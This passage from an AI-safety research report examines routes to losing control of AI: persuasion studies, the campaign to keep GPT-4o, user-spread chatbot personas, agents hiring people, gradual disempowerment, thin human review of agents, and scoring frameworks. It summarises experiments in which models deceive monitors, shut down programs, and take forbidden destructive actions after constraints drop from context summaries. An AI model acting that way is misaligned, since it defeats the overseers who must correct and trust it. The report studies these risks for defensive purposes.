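The fourth experiment measured what people did. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

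These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

One conversation has too little lasting effect to sustain a movement for years, but it could still mislead an official who is about to decide whether to release a model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong aims could sway the people who audit it. Their evidence is indirect, since volunteers giving away part of a £1 bonus have much less at stake than an auditor and no training in spotting manipulation. No one has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

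### Users who defended a model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users objected under the slogan #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments from Japanese and English speakers, including a Japanese user who described GPT-4o as "like a friend of my heart". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the protest was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o that February.

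A researcher cited in the same work called the attachment a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A system could therefore hinder its own shutdown without planning to. People who liked GPT-4o organised the campaign, remembered their grievance and kept up the pressure, and none of this required the model to have information about OpenAI's plan to replace it.

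But attachment explains only part of the campaign. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds signs of attachment, such as describing the model as a companion, in 27% of 1,482 posts about the change. Other users complained that GPT-5 was worse at their work, that they had spent months learning to use GPT-4o, or that OpenAI should let them choose. People make the same complaints when a company discontinues other software they depend on.

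In a stranger set of cases, users spread a chatbot's character to other people. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mainly on Reddit. She found that in early April 2025, users began announcing that their chatbot had "awakened". Some then posted long manifestos on its behalf, often about spirals and consciousness. Nearly all the cases she could trace began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o.

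Some of these users spread what they call seeds, prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Others keep or share spores, files describing one particular character so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some eventually posted almost nothing but the chatbot's text. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, one told others that they were "being used as copy and paste bots". The paper also reports that the character started a project of some kind in about 30% of cases.

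Much of the long horizon here comes from the user. The spore serves as memory, and the user supplies the persistence, for example by posting again after moderators delete the last message. OpenAI also supplied some memory in April 2025, when it let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Users partly attributed what happened to this change.

Lopez compares the harmful cases to parasitism, since the character spreads at its user's expense. She thinks this most likely happens without any intent to harm, much as biological parasites follow their instincts. The most detailed critic in the comments on her post thought "misguided altruism" a better description. The critic argued that people who believe a sentient being is in trouble naturally post strange text on its behalf, and that describing only how the text spreads would be like explaining Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe.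 Lopez answered that a parasite is still a parasite if its host is happy to help, and that many users acted partly from an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, covers what the comparison predicts and describes it as imperfect in important ways.

The critic's view matters for control because people who act on a belief can drop it. Lopez's observations support this, since users most often recovered when the chatbot told them too blatant a lie, and the phenomenon declined noticeably after August 2025. Her account has no comparison group and no estimate of how many ChatGPT users behaved this way, so it shows that short replies can lead some people into months of work, but not how often.

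### Agents that pay people

An agent with money can pay people to act for it without having to persuade them. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, people and AI agents can offer paid tasks, such as photographing a shop or delivering a parcel. The company now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but few of the people who signed up seem to have found work.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine had arrived through software connections rather than the web page. That doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to post them, since a person can write a program to do it. Some look automated. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system paid people to telephone an organisation and send the answers to an address on the poster's computer, where a program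 could read them.

The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places for workers at a median of $25 each and attracted tens of thousands of applications. But requesters filled only 0.8% of the places according to one of the paper's tables, or about 2.4% based on another of its counts.

The market still looked thin three months later. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Removing advertisements and other listings that weren't tasks left 779 of the 981. Of these, 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, based on reports from users or the site, and they came from only 20 account names. In August, one rival site had no open listings and another had four.

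Reporters found little work there either. WIRED journalist Reece Rogers offered himself for hire at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor, dismisses the claim that agents already manage human labour on a large scale, citing an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit.

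Hired workers also contribute something different from devoted users. Someone paid $10 to photograph a building doesn't know the larger plan and stops when the job is done. The agent or whoever runs it has to keep track of the plan, so small jobs give the agent physical reach without lengthening its horizon. The agent could instead hire a capable manager, hand over a broad goal and leave the planning to that person. The journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American that he had tried something close to this in a start-up run by AI agents. A video avatar interviewed the candidates, and the agents supervised the person they hired. Ratliff said it "went poorly".

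Workers may not know who employs them. In the February data, the site labelled the requester as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every one that arrived through software. A worker unwilling to work for an unsupervised agent would have had no reliable way to tell whether they were doing so.

### From influence to lost control

People can stop, disagree or notice that something is wrong, and they often do. Even in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 52% of the people who opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to the AI. But whether refusal protects anyone depends on whom a system needs. If only one engineer can approve a change to a monitor, her refusal stops it. A system that can use any willing person, however, can fail to persuade almost everybody and still get the help it needs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI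 systems every week, and one in ten thousand of them would be at least 70,000 people.

Those 70,000 people would usually still not threaten control. Misleading users harms them, sometimes gravely, but the company that runs the model can change it or switch it off. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers complained, but this was an ordinary commercial decision that it could have refused to make. The case would come closer to loss of control if a model's defenders included enough employees, legislators or large customers to make retiring it impractical.

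The characters that users spread are harder to switch off, because anyone with the right file can continue one on another company's model or on an open-weight model that no company can withdraw. No single operator controls these characters, but so far they have little power. The harm Lopez describes falls mainly on the users.

The remaining objection is that a system without a lasting aim pushes people in no particular direction. Its influence on one user would cancel its influence on another. That is true of random errors but not of a shared bias. Suppose a model has N conversations, and each moves its user one unit towards or away from some position. If p is the chance that it moves them towards it, the expected total is

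N(2p − 1)

and the typical random variation around that total is about √N. With 10,000 conversations and p = 0.5, the expected total is zero, and chance typically leaves about 100 units one way or the other. With p = 0.55, the expected total is 1,000. With a million conversations the figures are 1,000 units from chance and 100,000 from the bias. Nobody has to intend the bias, and every copy of a model shares it because every copy has the same weights.

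For the outputs to add up to a threat to control, their shared bias would also have to last, bring people together and affect whether people can correct or retire the system. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the effect of one conversation mostly fades, though people who talk to a chatbot every day may renew it. Users did come together in the campaign for GPT-4o and in the forums where they exchanged seeds. But most shared biases, such as a fondness for spirals, have nothing to do with correcting or retiring a system. A tendency to reassure people that they don't need to check the AI would be much more dangerous, especially where institutions rely on its advice.

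A feedback loop could strengthen a bias over time. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get into the training data of later models, but doesn't show that this has worked. The kind of selection Krueger and colleagues studied wouldn't require anyone to intend it, because a version that keeps its users would supply more of the data its developer uses to build the next version.

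A company might also introduce a bias on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models argue for. That would give a few people great power over everyone else, but they would still control the system.

Developers could look for a shared bias by asking many copies of a model the same questions about oversight and shutdown and checking whether the answers lean one way. METR's suite can't detect such a bias because it scores each attempt separately. Comparing several oracles, as Bostrom suggests, would help only if their biases differ, and systems trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake.

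## Institutions that rely on short-horizon systems

Institutions also act on AI advice, and they can keep doing so long after the employees who first asked for it have left. Passive loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another, can happen this way even if no AI output is long or hostile.

Suppose a bank has ten human checks on its lending, such as a second signature on large loans and a yearly review of refused applications. Managers ask an AI adviser how to save time, and it answers each question in less than a minute. One answer points out that the second signature hasn't changed a decision in two years. That is true, so the managers drop it. If such answers lead them to drop each remaining check with probability 10% a year, the average number left after n years is

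10 × 0.9^n

which gives about 3.5 after ten years and 1.2 after twenty. After 26 years the bank is more likely than not to have no checks at all. The adviser needs no plan and no memory of its earlier answers. Everything it tells the managers may be accurate, because a check that catches nothing for years can still be what deters a dishonest loan officer.

A constant 10% is probably too low for the later years. Suppose each check delays a loan by a day and nothing else takes any time. Dropping one of ten checks makes approval 11% faster, while dropping one of the last two doubles its speed. If each missing check added two percentage points to the yearly chance of dropping each remaining one, fewer than two would be left after ten years.

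### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to whole societies. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour and judgment to function. AI could remove that need, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

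In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves money, and one that insists on close human oversight may lose to faster rivals. As wages shrink, people account for less of the demand, and firms have less reason to serve them. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes replacing them more necessary.

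Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. That limit weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, because an idea could then spread without people who believe it.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, and they can refuse. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have the same effect, while automated police and armies would replace the people who might disobey an order.

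Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these institutions can run in any direction, so they may not keep one another in line. States regulate markets, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. Fixing the problem in one institution can also move it to another. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

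People could stay rich for a long time while losing their say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither form requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that seeks power. Drawing on safety engineering, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a system of many parts can become hazardous even when each AI in it does what its developers trained it to do.

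The argument is mostly theoretical, and its later steps assume much more than its early ones. For example, a system that writes one-minute answers can help a bank drop its checks. But human labour would become nearly worthless only if AI outperformed people at almost all mental work, including long projects, or if firms broke those projects into short pieces.

### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Police can try many ways of reducing reported crime and see which works. Preventing crime is harder to measure, and one way to reduce reports is to discourage victims from making them. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it advances measurable goals more than the ones people care about.

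At first people notice the problem and choose better measures. As AI-run institutions become more complicated, fixing the measures also becomes too hard for people, and they hand that work to AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and there would be real disagreement about whether companies and officials had pursued better purposes before.

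METR's tasks are work that people can measure quickly. If models improve faster on such tasks than on judgment, METR's chart tracks one side of the gap that worries Christiano. A rising horizon could be a warning of this kind of decline even if no system ever made a long plan.

The second part of Christiano's essay concerns systems that do seek influence, which brings it closer to active loss of control. He imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that the automated institutions beneath them ignore it. The leaders still have formal authority, but they lost control some time earlier without noticing.

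### How closely people check AI

The best recent evidence on human checking comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

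An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August Anthropic made it the default on most of its subscription plans. The evidence has weaknesses, since Anthropic was testing its own product and people may take more care with their own projects than with a test environment. But if the result is even roughly right, replacing the human check was sensible. Gradual loss of control is hard to resist because the people who remove a particular check may be right to do so.

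Users approved plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Some of the apparent decline in oversight may therefore be a change in how users oversee the agent.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba covering 647 customer service workers and about 680,000 chats in August 2024. In one group, an AI agent handled routine chats while the workers supervised it and dealt with harder chats themselves. When the agent met a problem beyond its ability, the supervisors took over and kept up the quality of service. But when the company's software alerted them to a frustrated customer, they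 sent fewer messages and looked less actively for a solution, often because the alert came after the customer was already upset.

Chats became shorter, and customers rated the routine ones lower. The supervisors gave more attention to their other chats, and overall quality hardly changed. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. AI agents have improved a lot since 2024, so the experiment is better evidence about supervisors than about AI.

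AI companies have gone furthest in replacing human review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report by Apollo Research, uses the companies' own figures to estimate how much staff still read. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, staff read at most about one in a million overall. At OpenAI, at most about one coding session in 10,000 went to people for review.

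A small share doesn't prove that oversight is weak, because 50 well-chosen transcripts could reveal a common problem. But AI systems choose and summarise those 50, so people will probably miss any kind of misbehaviour that the filters don't recognise. People still set the main research directions and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect those decisions to come under pressure too. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for human input. Removing that waiting would make the sessions five times as fast.

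Overriding AI more often would not always improve results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with two AI systems and found that only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers. The teams got 81.7% of the questions right, while people alone got slightly more than a third, so deferring usually helped. However, people who would get most answers wrong by themselves are also badly placed to notice when the AI is wrong.

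### Whether institutions would correct themselves

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and fight over it, so trends may split or reverse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

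The bank example can include this objection. Suppose that each year the bank also restores each missing check with probability r, perhaps after a scandal. The average number of checks then settles at

10r / (r + 0.1)

With r = 0.1 the bank keeps about five checks, and with r = 0.4 it keeps eight. The outcome depends on whether institutions restore checks as fast as they drop them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that r falls over time, because the voters, regulators and skilled staff who could restore a check are also losing influence. Public pressure can protect an AI system too, as it did when users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline will be smooth, but they don't show that the people who resist it will win.

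A more detailed model by the research group EleutherAI reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that help build their successors. Unlike the bank example, it includes systems whose behaviour makes later ones harder to oversee. On its central assumptions, such behaviour levels off at about a quarter of the work AI does on building AI. Detecting and fixing it three to six times as effectively would bring the share just under 10%, the group's somewhat arbitrary line for high risk. In the model, people don't hand over control at any single moment.

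### Responsibility on paper

Legal responsibility for what their AI systems do gives firms a reason to prevent harm, but it may not give them a strong reason to keep people in charge, as another objection claims it does. A firm worried about lawsuits might choose the automated check from Anthropic's experiment, since it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

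Responsibility also doesn't guarantee effort. Alibaba's supervisors were responsible for completing every chat, yet they did less for the angriest customers. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that reviewers who click through a checkpoint provide only the appearance of oversight. Of 63 people who briefly tried its tool for reviewing research literature, 22 said they would trust the AI's summaries without further checking. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people could likewise keep their votes and offices after a political system's real decisions have moved elsewhere.

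### Taking decisions back

People can still reverse most of these changes. A Claude Code user can leave automatic mode by pressing two keys, so this kind of delegation is far from a loss of control.

Reversal can become harder over time, though. If the bank has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan, it can reinstate a rule requiring human review in a day but may need years to train the reviewers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this kind of dependence to reliance on a power grid, which a country could not switch off without immense harm. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano went further and imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. His second point assumes that the systems would resist, but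 the bank would have its problem even if its AI adviser cooperated fully.

### A political problem or a loss of control

Some would see all of this as a political problem. On this view, if automation makes a few company owners very powerful, the problem is that too few people have control, and the remedies are elections, taxes and competition law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that people will lose their influence permanently. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss must also explain why the usual remedies would fail.

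The two cases differ in whether anybody could still change course. If the bank's owners could restore the checks tomorrow and choose not to, they are in control, however badly they treat their customers. If they wanted to restore the checks but couldn't, because nobody understood the lending system well enough to intervene, they would have lost control even though no one had taken it. The early stages of gradual disempowerment are mostly of the first, political kind, and the available remedies are mostly political too. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, since owners who are content with the results have no reason to find out whether they could still intervene.

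### What horizon length reveals about this path

People can begin handing over decisions to AI systems at very short task horizons. Approving a command takes a person seconds, and the average chat in the Alibaba experiment lasted under eight minutes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competency required for gradual loss of control as "variable", which fits these cases.

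Longer horizons do affect how far the process can go. If a system can finish only ten-minute jobs, someone has to plan the work and combine the results, and that person may notice mistakes. A system that can do a week's work removes many of these chances to catch them. Each remaining check also delays the work more, because an agent that could have worked through the night sits idle until someone approves its next step. Anthropic gave this delay as one reason for its automated check, which lets agents run for hours without interruption.

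A model's task horizon doesn't measure how much people have handed over to it. Two banks could use the same model while one kept all ten checks and the other kept none, and METR's chart would not distinguish them. An evaluator would have to study the banks. One way is to plant errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and count how many the staff catch. Another is to switch the AI off for a week and see which work stops. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Pistillo and colleagues propose a common reporting standard for AI companies, since each company now chooses which figures to publish and how to calculate them.

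## How the dimensions combine

Suppose an evaluator scores two AI systems from 0 to 1 on three dimensions: the length of the tasks they finish, the breadth of their skills, and their performance against people who resist. System X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and system Y scores 0.6 on all three. The evaluator has to combine the scores to decide which system poses the greater risk of loss of control, and three common methods do not all give the same answer.

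| Rule | System X | System Y | Ranked as riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 | X |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.22 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | Y |

An average lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another. The minimum is set by the weakest dimension, so raising any other score has no effect until that one rises. The product is a middle option. It is zero if any score is zero, but when all scores are above zero, raising any of them raises the product.

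X's low score comes from the dimension that evaluators measure worst. If its true score against opponents were 0.3, the product of its scores would be 0.24 and X would rank above Y.

### What each rule assumes

If the scores are probabilities and loss of control requires three independent conditions, the product of the scores is the chance that all three hold. But conditions that tend to hold in the same circumstances coincide more often. The chance that all three hold can then be as high as the lowest score, so the minimum is the upper limit. People who agree that every condition is necessary may therefore still disagree about whether to use the product or the minimum. The gap between the two grows with the number of conditions. If eight conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, all eight hold 17% of the time if they are independent and 80% of the time if they always hold together.

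Most scores in AI evaluation are shares of test tasks that a model passes, not probabilities of this kind, so they depend on how hard the tasks are. Suppose the evaluator replaces half of the tests against opponents with easy ones that both systems pass. X's score on that dimension rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and Y's from 0.6 to 0.8. X's product is now 0.45 and Y's is 0.29, so the ranking has reversed although neither system has changed.

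The product and the minimum also assume that a system needs every skill itself. X would not need to be good at hiding if an employee hid its activity for it, or if nobody was looking. On the two remaining dimensions X's product is 0.81 and Y's is 0.36. A more realistic picture has several routes to loss of control. All the conditions on a route must hold for it to work, but only one route has to work. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the chances of independent routes, then

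risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

and three routes with a 10% chance each give a risk of 27%. An evaluator would need a list of the routes before calculating anything, and nobody has a complete one.

### When the choice of rule matters

If one system scores higher than another on every dimension, all three rules rank it higher. The rules can disagree only when each system scores higher on some dimensions. Capabilities are fairly close to the first case, since the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared rank models in similar orders.

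Tests of safe behaviour look quite different. Li and colleagues, in their comparison of safety benchmarks for AI agents, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. These covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and goals pursued at the expense of safety rules. To measure agreement they used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically and 0 when the rankings cancel out completely. W was 0.10, and random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. For four rankings, the average rank correlation between pairs is

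(4W − 1) / 3

which here gives about −0.2.

Twelve models are a small sample, and measurement noise also lowers W. Still, a model that refuses harmful requests may be easy to hijack through a web page. If a risk score includes dimensions such as these, the rule for combining them will often determine which system ranks as more dangerous.

### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, put a product to the test in November. They start from criminology, where some theories explain harmful conduct by a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control, all present together. METR's study of rogue deployments similarly looked for means, motive and opportunity. Their score is

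LoC = M × C × E

M (misaligned motive) averages five aspects of a model's behaviour: curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a preference for AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the cost of truth or safety). C (harm-enabling capability) averages autonomy, hacking skill and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. E (monitoring evasion) averages situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage of monitors. Huang and colleagues measure these 13 aspects with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

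The framework multiplies the factors together but averages the scores within each factor. Averaging within E raises a model's E score for noticing a monitor, even if the model never acts on what it notices. Across the models, situational awareness averaged 0.71, but deliberate underperformance averaged only 0.18 and sabotage 0.21.

Task horizon plays a small role in this score. The closest equivalent is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software faults. It makes up half of the autonomy score and therefore a sixth of C. A model whose SWE-bench Verified score improved from 0.5 to 0.8 would gain 0.05 on C. If C had been 0.6, the overall score would rise by about 8%.

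Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, scored between 0.06 and 0.17, though these scores are not probabilities of losing control. To test whether the scores predict anything, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each combining one aspect from each factor, and made 20 versions of each, for a total of 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent has to train a classifier on a computer that is short of memory because another program is using it. The agent fails if it shuts down the other program and convinces the monitor, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, that this was routine optimisation. In every scenario, the agent fails only if it commits the forbidden act and the monitor misses it.

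Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a wide 95% interval for the correlation, roughly 0.54 to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues paired each model with each scenario, using only the three aspects that define the scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. It was positive in all four groups of scenarios, from 0.51 for agents that alter their own capabilities to 0.64 for agents that work together to get around restrictions.

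### Whether capability alone would do as well

Huang and colleagues conclude from comparisons between models that capability alone cannot explain the risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro is more prone to failure, which they attribute to evasion. Qwen3.5-27B, which is much smaller than the largest Qwen model, failed in 32% of cases and did worse than GPT-5.2 in several scenarios.

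Those comparisons show that a ranking by capability would get some pairs wrong, but not how much the product adds. Huang and colleagues do not report correlations for capability, autonomy or either of the other factors alone, and they do not compare the product with an average or a minimum of the same three factors. Evasion (E) varied more between models than motive or capability did, so it may drive most of the ranking, and a score based on E alone might have a correlation close to 0.84. Huang and colleagues already have the data to check this.

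One of their experiments can serve as a rough test of the rule. They retrained Qwen3.5-27B to weaken the three motives on which it scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. In a separate experiment, they told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at, and the rate fell from 32% to 30%. With both measures, it was 22%.

If the effects multiply, the combined rate should be

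0.32 × (0.25/0.32) × (0.30/0.32) ≈ 0.23

and if they simply add, it should be 0.32 − 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.23. The observed 22% fits both. A strict minimum fits less well, because weakening a factor that isn't the bottleneck should have no effect, but the monitor's two-point improvement could easily be chance.

The factors are not independent either. Huang and colleagues ran three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%. It generally raised capability as well. If the factors are multiplied, these gains compound, so a 25% rise in both M and C raises the overall score by 56%, compared with at most 25% if the factors are averaged. If multiplying is right, improving a model's reasoning may raise the risk much faster than its capability scores suggest.

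### The same aspects on both sides

The correlations may also be circular, because Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the aspects that make up the score. In one of their deception tests, a model has just deleted a script that got in its way, and the test counts how often a monitor accepts the model's false explanation. The memory scenario tests nearly the same skill. Predicting scenario results accurately from the score would be useful, but it would not show that either one measures loss-of-control risk in real use.

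The definition of failure also favours the product. A case counts only if the model commits the harmful act *and* the monitor misses it, and the rate at which two things happen together tends to behave like a product. If Huang and colleagues had also counted harmful acts that the monitor caught, evasion would have mattered less and another rule might have fitted better.

It is also unclear how much the scenarios depend on a model's own motives. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to hide a copy of a piece of malware before deleting the original. A model may do this because it was told to, or decline because it was trained to refuse such instructions. GPT-5.2's low failure rate could partly reflect such training, which would make M less important than its equal place in the formula implies.

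The result is still informative because the test items were separate from the 400 cases, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about power could easily have failed to predict what it did with a command line. But the scenarios don't cover everything in the score. Autonomy appears in eight of the 20 scenarios and situational awareness in none, so the scenario-level correlation of 0.57 is no evidence about situational awareness. Scenarios written by people who had never seen the 13 aspects would be a much harder test.

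### Missing constraints and available actions

Every scenario in that study gives the model an opportunity to do harm. In *The Missing Boundary*, a September 2026 study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, Ying, Wu and colleagues varied the opportunity and kept the model the same. They use "loss of control" for any effect on the outside world that the operator has not authorised, which is much narrower than this report's meaning. Most of their cases would be deviations in Stix and colleagues' terms.

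Their experiments depend on a common feature of AI agents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long job the software around it replaces the history with a summary, which can keep the goal and the progress so far but drop what the agent must not do. In one task, the operator asks an agent to plan how to reverse a failed software update, forbids it to carry out the plan, and tells it to wait for the release owner if a check fails. After the check failed, the agent changed the live system when the summary mentioned only the goal and the available reversal, but the same model asked the owner for permission when the summary kept the prohibition.

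Ying and colleagues independently varied the pressure to reach the goal (such as a deadline), whether the summary dropped the constraints, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. The tasks were legitimate and always had a permitted solution. Five models each did six kinds of task five times under each of the eight combinations, for 1,200 runs. The table shows how often agents did something unauthorised, with each figure based on 300 runs.

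| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Constraints dropped | 0% | 55% |

If the effects of dropped constraints and an available action were additive, the rate with both present would be 9.3%. The actual rate was 55.0%, and the extra 45.7 points come from their combination. Pressure had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate by 3.2 points overall and by 11.4 points, from 49.3% to 60.7%, when both other conditions were present. One of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

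Part of this pattern is true by construction. An agent can't take a forbidden action that doesn't exist, so the zeros in the left column are no discovery. The informative comparison is in the right column, where dropping the constraints multiplied the rate by about six. The table can be written as

rate = O × (9.3% + 45.7% × D)

where O is 1 if the forbidden action is available and D is 1 if the summary has dropped the constraints. Opportunity multiplies everything else, while the constraints do not, because agents that still had them sometimes broke them.

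In ten further kinds of task, 250 runs combined pressure, dropped constraints and an available action, and 62% ended in a violation. Ying and colleagues repeated all 250 runs, restoring the constraints and changing nothing else, and found no violations, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

Circumstances can change the violation rate even when capability stays the same. Both sets of runs used the same models, with the same task horizons, but the violation rate rose from 0% to 62%. The model did matter once circumstances allowed a violation. Rates then ranged from 30% for Tencent's hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax M2.7, and hy4-preview often stopped to ask for approval even though its summary no longer mentioned it.

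It is fair to say that these agents never escaped control, because nobody had told them what was off limits at the moment of decision. Restoring one sentence solved the problem, which would not have worked on a system that resisted oversight. The study therefore shows how an obedient agent can do serious unauthorised damage, but it does not test motive or evasion.

The researchers also removed the constraints on purpose, whereas real software sometimes does so by accident, and nobody knows how often. Li and colleagues cite incidents in which agents took destructive actions and resisted shutdown after a summary had discarded their safety instructions.

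Horizon length has an indirect role here, because a model that can do longer tasks will have its history summarised more often. If each summary had a 5% chance of losing a particular constraint, that constraint would survive 20 summaries only 36% of the time. Longer tasks can therefore worsen the circumstances as well as reflect greater skill, but a developer could cancel this effect by storing the constraints outside the summary. In a comparison on four kinds of task where violations had been common, no agents broke the constraints when their summaries kept them, while 87% did when the summaries left them out.

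### Eight properties and no formula

Uuk and colleagues' October review covers 19 studies and eight properties that accounts of loss of control depend on. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measures the property it is meant to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote.

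Each answer could be "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" answer made a study's evidence "speculative". If most answers were "proceed with caution", the property was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. If most were "reasonable", it was rated "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Some studies bear on more than one property, so there are 25 assessments. The last column shows how the verdicts change under stricter and more generous grading.

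| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter / more generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
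| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

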